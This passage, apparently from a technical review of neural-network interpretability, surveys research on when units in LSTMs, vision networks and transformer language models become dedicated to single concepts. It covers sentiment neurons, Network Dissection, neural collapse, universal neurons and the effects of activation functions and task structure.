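LSTMs trained on text fit this account fairly well. In 2016, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues published a study of LSTMs that predicted the next character of *War and Peace* or of computer code. Some units were active only inside quotation marks, brackets or "if" statements, and another counted down to the end of the line. One unit could track quotations of about 230 characters, although training passed errors back through only 100 characters. Holding a value for that long requires a forget gate very close to 1. With the gate at 0.99, about 10% of the stored value would remain after 230 steps,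 compared with about 79% at 0.999. Most of the units had no clear interpretation.

The clearest evidence that a network uses such units comes from grammar. In "the boy near the cars greets the girl", the verb must agree with "boy", not "cars". In 2019, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found one unit in an LSTM language model that tracked singular subjects and another that tracked plural ones. Removing them seriously harmed agreement across an intervening noun but not in short sentences such as "the boy greets the girl". Other units, strongly connected to these two, stayed active from the subject to its verb, marking how long the number had to be kept. The network seemed to handle agreement between neighbouring words with a distributed code, so it encoded number both in dedicated units and across many units.

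The "sentiment neuron" is less clear-cut. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character of online product reviews. A threshold on just one of those units then separated positive film reviews from negative ones with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.9% for a classifier that used the whole layer. Fixing the unit at a high or low value also made the network write positive or negative reviews.

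Donnelly and Roegiest reproduced the sentiment neuron in 2019 and found that removing it only slightly reduced how accurately a classifier could read sentiment from the layer. They then removed more units, starting with the most informative, and accuracy had barely fallen after 4,000 were gone. The remaining hundred or so, the least informative in the network, still predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment neuron alone, and random groups of 100 units usually did better. The sentiment neuron is therefore a convenient place to read and change sentiment, but other units also carry information about it. These ablations tested what a classifier could read from the layer, and did not test how losing those units would affect the text the network generates.

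LSTMs also develop selective units for features they don't need to store for long. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez reported in 2018 that 40 of the 256 units in a character-level model had a pattern they could interpret, including one that responded at the ends of words. Other researchers have found units for single characters, such as the space. Differences in how long features must be stored can't explain why these features have their own units.

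### A separate subspace for each position

A network can also hold a list by giving each position its own set of directions, or subspace. Suppose a spot can appear at six places around a circle, 60 degrees apart, and the network represents each place by two coordinates:

$$v(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

If the layer adds two spots in the same plane, 0 and 180 degrees sum to (0, 0), and so do 60 and 240. The sum therefore doesn't distinguish the two pairs. It also loses the order, because 0 followed by 60 gives the same sum as 60 followed by 0. If the two spots instead use planes at right angles to each other, the layer holds four numbers, and one can read each spot without interference from the other. Three positions need six dimensions this way, whereas giving every place at every position its own unit would take 18 units.

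The planes need not line up with the units. With first-spot coordinates $(a, b)$ and second-spot coordinates $(c, d)$, four units could have the activations

$$a+c, \qquad a-c, \qquad b+d, \qquad b-d$$

Every unit then responds to both positions, so a search for dedicated units would find none, but sums and differences of units still recover all four numbers exactly. As in the earlier examples, saturation would limit how well this works.

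Recurrent networks tend towards this solution even without training. Ignoring the activation function, a hidden layer that starts at zero and receives inputs $x_1$ to $x_T$ ends in the state

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} W^{\,T-t}\,U x_t$$

where $U$ holds the input weights and $W$ the recurrent ones. Each new word multiplies the memory of the earlier ones by $W$ once more. If $W$ acts like a random rotation of a large layer, the same word points in almost unrelated directions at different positions. A network can then learn to read each position separately.

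Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, recorded thousands of neurons in monkeys that remembered a sequence of locations and reproduced it after a delay. During the delay, the activity was close to a sum of separate low-dimensional parts, one for the first location, one for the second, and so on. This description also held for sequences not used to derive it. Large, overlapping groups of neurons contributed to the different parts, and the population, rather than single neurons, represented the combination of place and order.

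Botvinick and Plaut's network had learned something similar. It coded each letter together with its position, so the same letter had a different representation at each place in the list. Bowers, Damian and Davis (2009), in *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models*, criticised this solution because most other theories of short-term memory use one representation of a letter for every position and store the order separately. When they trained such a network on 25 letters, it nearly always failed to recall a 26th. But a network with a subspace for each position doesn't have to learn every pairing of item and position separately. If the subspaces have the same internal layout, as in the example of the six places, the network can represent a new item in all of them.

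Neither Bowers's group nor Martin tested whether the layer stores each position in its own subspace. Bowers's group recorded responses to single words, and Martin recorded how units responded to each word as it arrived. Separate subspaces would appear in what the layer retains of the first word as the fourth arrives. Martin did find that most units selective for a word or letter at the first position lost that selectivity at one or more later positions. A label based on a recurrent unit's response to the first item may therefore be wrong later in the sequence, and a linear probe trained at one position may fail at another.

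## Distance from the output layer

A classifier's output layer is localist by design, with one unit for each class, or for each word fragment in a language model. The training target is a one-hot code, which is 1 for the right unit and 0 for all the others. If this code spread backwards through the network, dedicated units should be most common in the hidden layers closest to the output.

### One-hot outputs in small networks

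In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer on made-up data. Each input was a list of 500 bits belonging to one of ten classes. Every class had its own block of 50 bits that were 1 in all its members, and a random third of the other 450 bits were also 1. The standard training set had 50 inputs per class, and every network learned to classify them all correctly.

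Gale and colleagues worried that a one-hot output might artificially create dedicated units in the hidden layer. Their standard networks therefore used a distributed output code, with 25 of the 50 output units on for each class. They counted a hidden unit as dedicated if its gap exceeded 0.05, a much looser threshold than the 0.5 used in the first studies of recurrent networks.

Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units passed the test, which required a unit's sums for all 50 members of a class to lie beyond its sums for the other 450 inputs. The number of passing units was highest in layers of about 1,000 units, and the share was highest in layers of about 500. Chance could explain such units in Martin's recurrent networks, but not here. In an untrained unit with random weights, the average sums for two classes typically differ by only about two-thirds of the spread within a class, which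 is too little to separate one class from all the others.

When Gale and colleagues switched to ten one-hot output units, the number of dedicated hidden units fell sharply, although they had feared it would rise. They suggest that a network benefits from having a few dedicated units somewhere and adds hardly any if the output layer already provides them. This explanation is a guess. The switch also cut the number of output units from 50 to 10, so a ten-unit distributed code would have been a better comparison.

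The input data mattered too. Networks had more dedicated units when there were fewer examples per class or fewer random 1s. They had fewer when some of the bits in each class's shared block were randomly set to 0. In layers of 500 units, the number of dedicated units was roughly

$$20.6 - 30.7\sqrt{P}$$

where $P$ is the share of the block set to 0. Losing just 10% of the block therefore removed almost half of the dedicated units. At about 40% there were none, although the share of 1s in the block was still nearly twice that in the rest of the input.

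Gale and colleagues also trained between 220 and 310 networks at each of five dropout rates:

| Dropout rate | Average number of dedicated units | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 21 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 35 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 74 | 0–125 |

An average of 74 units for ten classes means that many were duplicates, as one would expect if copies protect against dropout. But the usual dropout rates of 20 to 50% made little difference, and at 90% some networks had no dedicated units.

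From these results, Gale and colleagues predicted that most dedicated units in deep networks should be in the middle and higher layers. The last hidden layer should have few because it is next to the one-hot output. The earliest layers should also have few because they have not yet extracted anything that the members of a class share.

The group's 2020 study of AlexNet partly tested the prediction. Gale and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer and the two hidden layers between it and the output, and found no unit with a positive gap. This result fits the prediction for the last hidden layer but does not support the prediction for the layers before it. They also calculated a graded version of the gap, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image from another class does. The highest score was only 0.08, for a unit in the last hidden layer, where dedicated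 units should be rarest if the prediction is right.

In one experiment with artificial images, at least 80% of viewers saw an object in the images for 59% of the output units, compared with under 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. The last hidden layer was not tested. Since every output unit stands for one class, a result of only 59% means that the method misses many units that have a clear meaning.

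### Object detectors in deeper layers

Other researchers have found that units for objects become more common towards the output. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used pictures in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to objects, parts, textures and other concepts. For each unit, they marked the places in the pictures where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared these places with the pixels labelled for each concept:

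$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

They called the unit a detector if this ratio, the intersection over union, was above 0.04.

In AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, while most detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last. Randomly rotating that last layer, which replaces single units with mixtures of units, removed 80% of the distinct concepts. Single units were therefore easier to interpret than mixtures, as they also were in ResNet-50. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a deeper network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

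The network used these units to classify scenes. The four most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The intact network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81% accuracy. Removing those four units lowered this to 64%, and removing the 20 most important lowered it to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing those 20 barely changed accuracy over all the scenes.

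Much of the conflict with the AlexNet results comes from differences in how selectivity was measured. One VGG-16 unit responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as airfields and runways. On a different set of photographs, a threshold on this unit distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. This is equivalent to a maximum informedness of about 0.71, below the 0.82 of the monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues did not count as a detector. They also checked three units that network dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in their respective networks, and none reached the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues had required. The number of units that meet a loose standard of selectivity can therefore rise with depth while no unit meets a strict one.

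The kind of concept matters as well. The 2018 prediction was about units for output classes. In a scene network, aeroplanes and snow are features that help to recognise several classes, and the one-hot output has no units for them. In VGG-16, the units that matched a concept most closely were those that mattered for many scenes, while units that mattered for only one scene or none were harder to interpret.

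Bau's group examined only convolutional layers. The standard AlexNet and VGG-16 have two more hidden layers between the last convolutional layer and the output, so the number of dedicated units could peak in the last convolutional layer and still be low in the last hidden layer. But Bau and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet without those two layers, so that the last convolutional layer came directly before the scene classes. They made this layer three times as wide, and it had many more detectors than its standard version. The extra width could explain the increase, but the one-hot output evidently did not prevent units for objects from forming in the layer right before it.

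In a network that generates pictures, depth can be separated from distance to a localist output, because the outputs are pixels. In the 15-layer generator of kitchen images that Bau and colleagues examined, units matching objects and parts were most common around the fifth layer. The layers near the output turn objects into pixels, so a unit that stands for an oven is less useful there. The information that the next layers use seems to predict where object units appear better than the number of layers to the output does.

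### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer of a classifier often becomes highly regular if training continues after the network has learned its examples. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three types of network on seven image datasets past the point where they classified almost every training image correctly. The activations for all the images in a class moved towards a single point, the class average. After subtracting the overall average, the class averages also became equally long and equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approached

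$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

which is an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its average. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

The definition fixes the angles between the classes but lets the whole arrangement point any way in the layer. Here are two codes for four classes that both satisfy it:

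| Class | Four units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |

In both codes, the cosine between any two classes is −1/3 after we subtract the overall average. But the first code consists entirely of dedicated units, while every unit in the second responds equally to two classes. So we can't tell from neural collapse alone whether a layer has dedicated units.

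With ReLU units and the right data, it can. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights. They assumed that inputs from the same class point in similar directions and inputs from different classes in opposing ones. Under some further conditions, they proved that the class averages end up at right angles to each other, before any subtraction. For two classes with average activations $a_j$ and $b_j$ in unit $j$, this means that

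$$\sum_j a_j b_j = 0$$

If the activation vectors for different classes are orthogonal in the layer just before a one-hot output, the dot product of any two is zero. ReLU activations are never negative, so every term in that dot product must be zero, and no unit can be active for both classes. Each active unit then responds to only one class, though a class may have several units.

The proof does not cover the networks in the 2018 result, which appears to show the opposite. Those networks used sigmoid units, and their inputs from different classes were far from opposed, with a cosine of about 0.4 between classes and about 0.5 within a class. Neural collapse probably doesn't apply to AlexNet either, because it classified only a little over half of its 1.3 million photographs correctly. Even in networks that do collapse, the pattern describes the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse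 for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example in which new images did not collapse in the same way.

### Neurons at different depths in transformers

Language models can't show this form of neural collapse for every word fragment, because it needs $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 fragments but a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Its MLP neurons can still specialise, and how they do so varies with depth.

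In the early layers, many neurons help combine word fragments into longer units of meaning. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such neurons in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes limited to one or a few neurons. For 21 compound words, such as "social security", they found neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the compound from its two words used separately. In a larger body of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

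The model can still identify "social security" by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer respond to it. Some other phrases activate one of the three even more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. Word pairs are well suited to feature superposition because only one pair can end at any position, so the model never has to represent two pairs at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues expect neurons used in this way to have large incoming weights and large negative biases, a combination that was most common in the first quarter of the layers. This is indirect evidence, since weights and biases can have such values for other reasons.

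The middle layers have the best candidates for dedicated neurons. One neuron responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in the programming language Go. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised its loss on French by 8% and hardly changed its loss on other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that information about the language or type of document is important enough to justify a whole neuron. Several such properties can also be present at once, which makes superposition more harmful.

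The researchers do not claim to have proven that each of these neurons represents a single concept. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many neurons for programming code do not activate on comments in the code. A random sample of text could also miss rare, unrelated inputs that activate a neuron.

Late neurons are easier to understand from their effect on the output. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that converts the residual stream into predictions gives one number for each word fragment, roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers that fragment's score. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons that raise a related group of fragments, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others that lower such a group. Neurons that raise a group became more common from about halfway through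 the model, but at the very end those that lower a group were more common. The pattern was the same in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium and largely the same in five Pythia models.

The neurons that lower the scores of years were active far more often when the next word was a year. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons correct overconfident predictions. A neuron can have a narrow, easily described effect on the output while its activation indicates something less obvious, in this case that a year is likely but not certain. These late neurons come closest to the output layer's localist code, but they mostly affect groups of words rather than single words.

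### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues found that separately trained models have few neurons in common, which suggests that the data and the position in the network don't fully determine which concepts get their own neurons. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of four other models whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation they got with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5. A little over 1% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, and about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

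Universal neurons, which have close matches in other models, look more like dedicated units than other neurons do. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally respond very strongly. A neuron's best match in another model was usually at a similar depth. In the first two layers of GPT-2 Medium, many universal neurons responded to one particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Neurons that respond to the previous word were most common in layers 4 to 6, while neurons for grammatical features such as plurals occurred at every depth. Nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers raised or lowered the probability of groups of words.

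Only 1 to 4% of neurons match closely across models, which is evidence that the data and the architecture leave a lot of freedom in how a model uses its neurons. The share of neurons dedicated to a single concept could be higher, because a dedicated neuron doesn't need a close match in another model. For example, one model might have a neuron for Canada while another has separate neurons for Canadian places and Canadian politicians.

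In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers. Removing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others reportedly changed them very little. This would mean that about 95% of the MLP neurons contribute almost nothing, which is hard to believe and needs replication. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, which alone could give them larger effects.

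*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) extends the reading of weights to newer models. It calculates the kurtosis of a neuron's effects on the vocabulary, which is high if the neuron strongly affects a few word fragments and barely affects the rest. Among neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the typical one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a newer OLMo model, high kurtosis developed early in training and was concentrated in the middle and final layers.

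For neurons that mix several concepts, one study searched for directions close to the neuron's weights with higher kurtosis, repeating the search up to 50 times per neuron and ignoring words already accounted for. A language model then described each direction and wrote new text to fit the description. In two middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron responded more strongly to this text than to neutral text for 71% and 58% of the directions, compared with 20 to 25% for a random baseline. In an early and a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 46% and 47%. Many neurons in these models therefore seem to combine several concepts, even at depths where single neurons are easiest to interpret.

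The rise in kurtosis with depth may partly be an artifact of the measure. Late neurons write almost directly to the output, so their weights should make sense as lists of words. Early neurons act mainly through later layers, so one that was perfectly dedicated to a concept could still affect thousands of words slightly and have a low kurtosis.

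## The structure of the task

One of the oldest arguments for dedicated units is that they help a network learn arbitrary pairings, such as names and faces. People who look alike don't usually have similar names, so a network that names faces has to produce very different outputs for similar inputs. In a distributed code, similar faces share units, so what the network learns about one face also affects its outputs for others like it. Giving each face its own unit would prevent this.

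Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, list several theories that rely on this idea. According to one, the hippocampus stores one-off events in sparse, selective codes. According to another, readers need a unit for each word to pronounce irregular spellings. Most of the theories require sparse codes rather than strictly dedicated units.

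### Arbitrary pairings

The 20-word network of Hinton and colleagues, which learned a distributed code for arbitrary word meanings, was an early test. Vankov and Bowers ran a much larger set of tests on networks with one hidden layer. In every case, the wanted output was a random pattern over 50 units. They counted a hidden unit as localist if its gap exceeded 0.5 in either direction:

| Inputs | Outputs | Localist units |
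|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 random patterns | One per pattern | None |
| 500 random patterns in 50 groups | One per group | None |
| 400 photographs of 40 people | One per photograph | None |
| 400 photographs of 40 people | One per person | About six per network, each for one person |

The first row covers 36 combinations of input density, layer size and number of patterns, with ten networks for each. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 did not change the results with random patterns.

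Arbitrary pairings are therefore not enough to produce dedicated units. The only units that passed appeared in the less arbitrary of the two photograph tasks, where all ten photographs of a person shared an output. Vankov and Bowers suspected that graded pixel values also mattered, since their random patterns had only two values. But the same photographs produced no localist units when each had its own output, and the researchers admit they have no good explanation.

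### Regular and arbitrary classes

The theories about names and irregular words concern tasks in which each item has its own output, so a selective unit would respond to a single item. In classification, a selective unit responds to a whole class. If the labels are arbitrary, no simple feature distinguishes the members of a class, and a unit could respond to the whole class only by memorising its members. Arbitrary labels should therefore make units less selective for classes.

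Martin found this in four experiments using maximum informedness, a measure that can differ even between units with no positive gap. The first experiment used artificial data with ten classes and varied how similar the inputs were within and between classes. Average informedness was 0.81 when members of a class were very similar and the classes were far apart, and between 0.58 and 0.65 when inputs from the same class were no more alike than inputs from different classes. Vankov and Bowers had varied similarity in much the same way, so their threshold may have hidden a real effect.

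In the second experiment, the more regular classes in a dataset had more selective units. But networks did not need a selective unit for every class. One network with nine working units classified all ten classes perfectly, although four of the classes had no unit that was most selective for them.

The other two experiments used handwritten digits. Martin either shuffled the labels among some of the classes or added four bright pixels to every image of a class, in a place unique to that class. These are the average informedness scores:

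| Number of classes changed | Shuffled labels | Added pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 10 | not tested | 0.55 |

Shuffling lowered selectivity steadily. Some of this drop may come from networks that never learned the task, since accuracy also fell, from 100% to 60% with eight shuffled classes. The added pixels always raised selectivity above its level with unchanged digits, but the effect peaked at five classes, and Martin could not explain why. Shorter training may be part of the reason. Networks stopped training once their loss was low enough, which took 701 passes through the data with unchanged digits but only 281 when every class had its own pixels, so units had less time to change in the second case.

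Even the regular classes rarely had dedicated units. In the experiment with added pixels, only 12 of about 30,000 units had a positive gap, and the largest gap was 0.19.

Shuffled labels also made activity sparser. The average unit responded to 62% of the ordinary digits, but to 47% when eight classes were shuffled. In the second experiment, units most selective for the most regular classes responded to over 80% of all inputs, while those most selective for the most arbitrary class responded to under 25%. The old theories may therefore be right that arbitrary tasks favour sparse codes, although in the first experiment activity was slightly sparser for the most regular dataset than for the arbitrary ones. Arbitrary labels also make single units matter more. When Morcos and colleagues progressively removed units from trained networks, accuracy fell faster in networks trained with more shuffled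 labels.

### Clustered data

Units can also specialise in groups of inputs that have no labels at all. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks to predict a number from inputs that fall into clusters, where a different feature matters in each cluster. For example, a vehicle's fuel use might depend mainly on its load if it is a lorry and on its speed if it is a sports car. If $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$ and $v_c$ is the direction that matters there, the target is

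$$y = g_c(v_c \cdot x) + \text{noise}$$

where $g_c$ is a curve such as a sine or a cubic. The network receives $x$ and $y$ but is never told which cluster an input belongs to.

The first experiment had 25 clusters and 60 inputs. Input 1 was close to 1 in the first cluster and close to 0 elsewhere, while input 26 determined the answer in the first cluster and was irrelevant elsewhere. Each of the other clusters had its own pair of inputs that worked the same way, and the last ten inputs never affected the answer. The hidden layer had 4,096 units.

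A unit's specialisation score measures how much of its incoming weight vector $w$ lies along one cluster's two directions:

$$S = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w \cdot \mu_c)^2 + (w \cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A unit with weights only on inputs 1 and 26 scores 1. Abedsoltan and colleagues called a unit specialised if it scored at least 0.9. They then calculated how much of its activity came from its own cluster:

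$$M = \frac{\text{mean squared activation in its own cluster}}{\text{sum of the mean squared activations in all clusters}}$$

With 25 clusters, a unit that responded equally to all of them would have $M = 0.04$.

They compared ReLU with GELU, a smoother version of it, and with two gated functions, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated unit calculates two weighted sums, puts one through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. To count as specialised, both sums had to align with the same cluster. Two further experiments used 50 clusters whose directions were not at right angles, with either one or three relevant directions in each. In the table, the first figure is the share of active units that were specialised, and the second is the share of those specialised units with $M$ above 0.5:

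| Activation function | 25 clusters | 50 clusters | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16%, 66% | 22%, 99.5% | 24%, 99.8% |
| GELU | 78%, 46% | 75%, 65% | 71%, 80% |
| ReGLU | 44%, 96% | 75%, 99% | 95%, 100% |
| SwiGLU | 58%, 72% | 40%, 69% | 63%, 57% |

ReLU's shares are low partly because it had many more active units. In the first experiment, about 3,900 ReLU units were active, compared with 250 to 430 for the other functions. About 400 ReLU units passed both tests, more than twice as many as with any other function.

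A specialised unit may not be monosemantic, because examples from other clusters also vary along the direction it uses. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weight of 1 on inputs 1 and 26 and no bias. Input 26 varies with a standard deviation of 1 in every cluster, so the unit is active on about half the examples from other clusters. Ignoring the slight noise in input 1, its mean squared activation is 1.92 in its own cluster and 0.5 in each of the other 24, which gives $M = 0.14$. If we raise the weight on input 1 to 3 and set the bias to −1, the mean squared activations become 4.99 and 0.075, and $M$ rises to 0.73. Both units have a perfect specialisation score.

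ReGLU probably does best on the second measure because its gate can switch a unit off completely outside its cluster, while the smooth functions let small values through. Requiring an $M$ above 0.5 is much weaker than requiring strict dedication, since up to half of the unit's activity can come from other clusters.

Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that small initial weights lead to specialised units in a simpler version of this task, with a ReLU network and the same cubic curve in every cluster. The outgoing weights start at zero and the incoming weights start in random directions. If the incoming weights start small enough, then at some point early in training each unit's weights lie almost entirely along the two directions of a single cluster.

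While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so the units barely affect one another. Each unit turns in whatever direction strengthens the relationship between its own activation and the target. The local maxima of this relationship all lie in directions that belong to a single cluster. A unit can balance between clusters, but a slight deviation sends it towards one of them. Which cluster it reaches depends on its random starting direction, so some clusters could be left without a unit. With $K$ clusters, $K\ln(K/\eta)$ units are enough to cover all of them with probability at least $1-\eta$. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, that is about 196 units.

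The theorem is about weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the units are monosemantic. It also covers only the start of training, and by the end of the experiments, fewer than a quarter of the active ReLU units were specialised.

Specialisation seems to let networks learn from fewer examples. The Recursive Feature Machine, which learns one set of important directions for all inputs, did about as well as the networks when there were one or two clusters, but fell behind as the number of clusters grew. With 50 clusters, the relevant directions together fill the whole space, so a single set of important directions can't exclude any. The networks performed more like a version of the method that was fitted to each true cluster separately.

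Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved a gap of this kind. As the number of clusters $K$ grows, on the order of $K^7$ examples are enough for a suitable network's error to approach zero, while no fixed power of $K$ is enough for the method with one set of directions. The proof assumes that training finds the best-fitting network within a limit on its weights, which gradient descent may not do. The comparisons don't include an equally capable network without specialised units, so they are better evidence for treating each cluster separately than for using single units to do so.

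### Variables that range freely together

Each input in these experiments belongs to only one cluster, but many tasks involve several variables at once, such as an object's colour and position. Whittington and colleagues showed that non-negative activity and an energy cost favour separate units for independent variables. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) found that this separation depends on whether the variables can take their extreme values in every combination, and that they need not be independent.

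In the earlier example, mixed units cost more because both variables could be −1 at the same time, which called for a large constant. If that never happens, a smaller constant will do. Suppose the pair $(s_1, s_2)$ is always $(\pm1, 0)$ or $(0, \pm1)$, with all four equally likely. Dedicated units have activations of $1+s_1$ and $1+s_2$. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit needs a constant of only 0.71:

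| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Dedicated units | Sum of squares | Mixed units | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 5 | 1.41, 1.41 | 4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 2 | 5 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
| Average | | | 3 | | 2 |

Mixing is now cheaper. For linear networks with penalties on activity and weights, Dorrell and colleagues proved exactly when separate units are best. For two variables that average zero, and whose lowest values are no further from zero than their highest, the condition is

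$$\big[\min(w_1s_1 + w_2s_2)\big]^2 + 2w_1w_2\langle s_1s_2\rangle > (w_1\min s_1)^2 + (w_2\min s_2)^2$$

for all nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where $\langle s_1s_2\rangle$ is the average product of the variables. In the table's example, weights of 1 and 1 give 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. If all four combinations of −1 and 1 are equally likely, the left side is 4 and the condition holds.

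Correlation matters much less. If two variables are each −1 or 1 and agree 90% of the time, their average product is 0.8. Weights of 1 and −1 then give $4 - 1.6 = 2.4$ on the left, which is still above 2. In this example, separate units remain best unless the variables are perfectly correlated.

If two concepts are zero unless present and never occur together, a unit that adds them has the same mean squared activity as two separate units combined, so the activity penalty favours neither code. If they sometimes occur together, the shared unit has higher mean squared activity, so the penalty favours separate units. This fits the tendency of networks with too few dimensions to combine features that rarely occur together, although in those networks combining features reduces the number of dimensions needed rather than the activity.

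Results for nonlinear networks broadly matched the theory. In one task, the input was a picture with a single bright pixel, and the network had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When every combination of region and position could occur, networks with ReLU units and both penalties used separate units for the two answers. Leaving out combinations at the corners of the range led to mixed units, but leaving out the diagonal did not. Correlations that kept the corners had less effect than leaving corners out, when both made the variables equally dependent.

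The same rule applies to variables that change over time. A linear recurrent network that has to produce two waves mixes them in the same units if one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, but separates them if the ratio is irrational. For example, a wave and another twice as fast can't both be at their lowest points at the same time, because $\cos 2t = 1$ whenever $\cos t = -1$. In another simulation, networks tracked position and displacement from a reward. They used separate units for the two variables as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed the variables only when every room had its reward in one of two fixed places.

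Correlated variables can also make a unit dedicated to one variable appear to represent several. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one object. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would find that the units for the third responded to both of the others.

The theory assumes that the layer preserves its inputs perfectly, which gives rare combinations as much influence as common ones. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare combinations no longer affected the best code. A combination that occurs once in a million inputs may therefore satisfy the condition without leading to separate units in practice.

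### Many tasks in one network

A network that performs several tasks could give each task its own units. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks that neuroscientists give animals, such as comparing two stimuli or remembering a location. After training, the units formed groups, each active in a different set of tasks. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) shows a network with 12 such groups. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018) describes similar groups in a network that answered questions about sequences of images.

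To compare two tasks, Yang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied across the inputs of each task:

$$\frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B}$$

The score is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A unit specialised by this measure may still respond to many different things within its task.

The result depends on the activation function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, retrained such networks on 11 of the tasks and compared two tasks that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% of the units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with only 30% with tanh.

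Saha and colleagues then removed parts of the layer to see whether they could damage one task and spare the other. A higher score means a cleaner separation:

| What they removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

So the tanh network separated the tasks to some extent, but along directions rather than units. This fits the earlier finding that ReLU units specialise more than tanh units. Searching over directions allows far more freedom than choosing units, so the higher scores are partly expected. However, Saha and colleagues tested the removals on data not used in the search.

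In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi studied tasks in which the right response depends on the context, such as judging an object's colour in one context and its shape in another. Single units specialised only when the network's representation of the inputs had a particular geometry before training. Otherwise, the network either separated the variables across the population without specialised units or learned no clear structure.

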